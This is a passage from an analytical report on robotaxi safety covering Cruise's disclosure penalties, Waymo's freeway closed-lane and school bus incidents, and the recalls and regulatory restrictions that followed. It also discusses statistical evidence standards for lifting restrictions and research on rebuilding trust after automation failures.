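All three penalties concerned Cruise's disclosures rather than its car's driving. They totaled about $2.1 million, while Cruise's owner, General Motors, had spent more than $10 billion on the company. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The scandal was not the only cause, then, but Cruise had still not restarted driverless rides 14 months after the crash.

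The crash and the incomplete disclosure did different kinds of harm. The dragging added to one woman's injuries and exposed a fault that could hurt others. Cruise estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles with the software it used before the update. If its fleet drove a million miles in the three weeks before the suspension, the chance of another such crash in that time was roughly 1% to 10%.

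Cruise's incomplete disclosure kept regulators from weighing that risk for themselves and gave them reason to doubt everything else the company had reported, including its mileage and minor crashes. A software update can correct how a car behaves after a collision, but making the company's earlier reports more believable requires an independent check of its records. The DMV would still have had grounds to restrict the car after full disclosure, because disclosure would not have made it any safer.

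Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has argued that society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies are transparent about safety. Cruise's case shows how much a company can lose by concealing a failure, but it does not show that people will forgive a failure that a company discloses.

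### Waymo on freeways

Waymo began offering driverless rides on freeways, the American equivalent of motorways, in November 2025. A year later it had withdrawn from them everywhere.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations |
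| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updated the software, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| July | Freeway rides returned, according to press reports |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
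| 5 November | Three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo filed two further recalls |

The dates up to June come from Waymo's recall report. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July, and Freedom Bunker reports that it began in Phoenix on 29 July. Waymo may have driven without paying passengers for the first few weeks.

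Passengers could do little when this happened. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a couple whose car drove through a construction zone in May while police chased it. Passenger Elliot Slade recalled that the car sped up despite the signs and lights, and that he told his fiancée they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential street.

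#### Why the June correction was not enough

Waymo said in its recall report that the May incidents may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June update addressed both problems. It also made the car slow down when it detected a possible construction zone, and made more remote assistance available there. Separate changes to Waymo's operations helped it identify planned roadworks in advance.

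The update also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only where the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. On 6 November, police were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 so that someone could clear debris. Freedom Bunker reports that several officers had to block the car with their cruisers before it stayed back. If the car had not detected a possible construction zone, it might not have applied the improved response.

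Waymo issued another update that day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes marked closed with cones. Routing cars around planned roadworks, for example, would reduce exposure and so lower the risk, but a car that meets an unplanned closure may be no better at recognising it.

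#### California's restriction and Waymo's answer

The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. According to CBS News, the department noted that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective action. The new restriction has no end date, and before it can be lifted, Waymo must show that its corrections work, with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

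Waymo went further than California required and stopped freeway rides in its other markets (Phoenix, Miami and Austin), according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The company continued rides on city streets and kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

Waymo said that the incidents on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and Potter quotes it as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The company described the November recalls as "standard steps" in improving its technology. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo attributed the closed-lane recall to unusual circumstances.

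The relevant rate is how often a car enters a closed freeway lane when it encounters one, and outsiders can't calculate that without knowing how many closures the fleet encountered. Waymo is right that the incidents were rare compared with its trips. It provides more than half a million a week, or nearly 3 million in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but most trips never encounter a closed freeway lane. Six incidents in April, seven in May and eleven in the autumn are also hard to describe as isolated.

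The lack of collisions in the 11 autumn incidents is only mildly reassuring. The zero-event bound from the section on vehicle safety still allows a collision chance as high as 24% per incident, and road workers on a freeway have no protection from a car that has already passed the cones.

By 30 November, Waymo still had no final remedy for the recall over closed lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that this recall covered 4,488 vehicles, which the company was keeping off freeways for the time being. The other recall concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November, before filing it.

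### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for school buses.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how two sensible features combined to make Waymo's cars behave dangerously. Waymo had designed the cars not to obstruct buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then determined that they were in its way and drove on to let it pass.

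Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin had counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports the district's complaint that five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. If so, the letter still gave the district a false impression of safety.

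Waymo declined to suspend service near schools because it believed its software update was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Suspending that service for a few hours each school day would have disrupted operations far less than a full shutdown and given the company time to check whether the update worked.

#### The wrong answer from Novi

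An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. Three human drivers passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

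The software had stopped the car correctly and sent the assistant the right question, so better software for recognising buses might not have prevented this. Waymo would also have to find out why the assistant was wrong. She may have had a poor view or too little time, or the question may have been badly designed. A simple safeguard would be to keep the car stationary whenever it detects an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers.

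Five human drivers passed the same bus, and Waymo's safety board considered how often people do this when deciding on the recall. That comparison is fair for judging overall risk, but it is a poor reason to tolerate the fault. One software error can affect thousands of cars, and children who have seen driverless cars wait may trust the next one to wait too.

#### What NHTSA is now examining

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the update had worked. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the query is not a finding and that the total number of incidents is not public.

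Even if most of the incidents came after the update, the update may still have reduced how often they happened. The faulty software was in wide use for about 9 weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and roughly 38 school weeks passed between then and the query. If there were 20 incidents before the update and 21 after, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters, from 2.2 to 0.55. If there were 20 before and 84 after, the rate would not have changed. NHTSA needs the number of encounters with stopped buses in each period to tell these cases apart.

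Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement, because schools were closed for much of the summer and many violations never lead to a citation. If cars had illegally passed 10 buses, and each pass had a one-in-five chance of a citation, there would still be an 11% chance of no citations. Waymo's own recordings of every encounter with a stopped bus would be far better evidence.

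### What evidence should end a restriction

Both of Waymo's cases involved a correction that the company considered adequate, followed by more failures of the same general kind. A regulator should therefore want more than a plausible cause and a finished update. Before lifting a restriction, it should ask for four things:

- **A match between causes and incidents.** The company should replay the recordings of every known failure with the new software and identify those it would not have prevented.
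- **A stated failure rate.** The regulator and the company should agree on the rate, and on what counts as a failure, before testing begins.
- **A test of the whole service.** It should include remote staff, maps and routing, because each can cause or prevent a failure.
- **Data that someone else can check.** These must include successful encounters, not just the failures.

#### How many clean encounters are enough

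Suppose the DMV would let Waymo back onto freeways if its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes they encounter. Waymo tests the cars with a specialist at the wheel. A car passes an encounter only if it stays out of the closed lane without the specialist's help, since otherwise the test would measure the specialist's driving.

If encounters with closures are independent, the zero-event formula used for deaths per mile also gives the length of this test. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, Waymo needs 2,995 consecutive encounters without a failure, which takes 60 nights at 50 closures a night. If one car fails, the total needed rises to about 4,740 encounters, and if two fail, it rises to about 6,300.

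These numbers are valid only if Waymo does not change the software during the count. If it corrects a fault after a failure, the earlier encounters tested a different version of the software. The count should restart after any change that could affect how the car handles closed lanes.

A car that only just meets the standard will almost certainly fail the test. Even a car that fails in 1 in 10,000 encounters, ten times better than required, has just a 74% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a failure. A sensible agreement would therefore allow a longer test after a single failure instead of treating it as proof that the car is unsafe.

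The variety of closures matters as much as their number. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, which suggests that one confusing layout can cause many cars to fail. If Waymo's 2,995 encounters were at only 100 sites, and cars at the same site nearly always did the same thing, they would provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests. The true failure rate could then be as high as 3 in 100. Test sites should differ in lighting, weather and the arrangement of cones, and some closures should be missing from the car's map.

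Even a limit of 1 in 1,000 may be too lenient. At that rate, if the whole fleet met 100 closures a day, it would enter a closed lane every 10 days on average, compared with about every 4 days during the autumn. To limit this to once a year, the rate would have to be below 1 in 36,500. Proving that on the road would take about 109,000 closures without a single entry, or three years of driving at 100 closures a day. That could not be done before the cars return, so the company would also need staged closures on a test track, simulations of unusual layouts, and a safety case showing that a car that does enter a closed lane slows down quickly enough to avoid hurting anyone working there.

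#### Returning in stages

No test can settle beforehand whether to trust Waymo's cars on freeways again, so the return to freeways should itself provide evidence while exposing few people to risk. Waymo could begin with empty cars on a few freeways in daylight, then carry passengers there, and add night driving last because the cars are likely to meet many more closures at night.

Each stage needs a stopping rule. Suppose the company agrees to withdraw if cars enter three closed lanes within the first 500 encounters. This rule would trigger a withdrawal about 1.4% of the time if the true rate were 1 entry per 1,000 encounters, and about 88% of the time if it were 1 per 100. Where workers are present, a regulator could reasonably require the company to stop after a single entry, even though this would sometimes interrupt a good service.

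Keeping a restriction too long also puts passengers at risk if they travel with more dangerous human drivers instead. Outsiders cannot estimate that risk for freeways because Waymo's published comparison excludes them, so the company has a reason to publish its freeway mileage and crashes.

### Whether apologies and explanations restore trust

In the experiments described earlier, trust fell after a fault and recovered as the automation kept working properly. People's trust after a failure also depends on what the company or the machine communicates, and researchers have tested whether these messages can restore it.

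Lying makes trust much harder to restore. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow had people play several rounds of a money game with a partner who at first kept the money they entrusted to him. Trust recovered once the partner had behaved well for a while, and a promise to change sped this up. When the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and sustained good behaviour. A game between individuals differs greatly from a regulator's dealings with a carmaker, but the result fits Cruise's experience.

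Repeated failures limit how much trust words can restore. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that made several mistakes. After each one, it apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. None of these responses fully restored people's ratings of its trustworthiness, and denial worked worst. Waymo has described its freeway incidents as largely isolated, which is not a denial but becomes more like one each time another car drives past the cones.

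An apology or promise can restore some trust in a machine that has not improved. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested this in a simulated evacuation. After a robot had guided people badly, an immediate apology or promise did little to restore trust. The same message was effective when people had to decide whether to follow the robot again. A company could similarly win back passengers by showing a reassuring message as they book, but it would be encouraging overtrust if the fault remained.

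People sometimes keep relying on a machine after it fails, even without an apology. Robinette and others staged a fire alarm with smoke in a real building for 26 people, some of whom had just watched a robot guide make mistakes. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 followed the robot when the alarm went off. They may have assumed that the experimenters would keep them safe, but passengers could make a similar assumption about a robotaxi that a regulator has allowed on the road.

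These experiments measured whether trust returned, not whether it was warranted. An explanation is more useful than an apology when it helps people see where they should trust the cars less. "We are sorry for the inconvenience and have improved how our cars handle roadworks" doesn't help a passenger decide whether to trust the car on her next trip. A better message would be: "Our cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times this autumn, after an update that we thought had fixed the problem. We have stopped all freeway trips. Before they resume, we will publish how many lane closures our test cars encountered and how many they entered." She could then keep using the service in the city and avoid it on freeways until the test results showed that the cars reliably stayed out of closed lanes.
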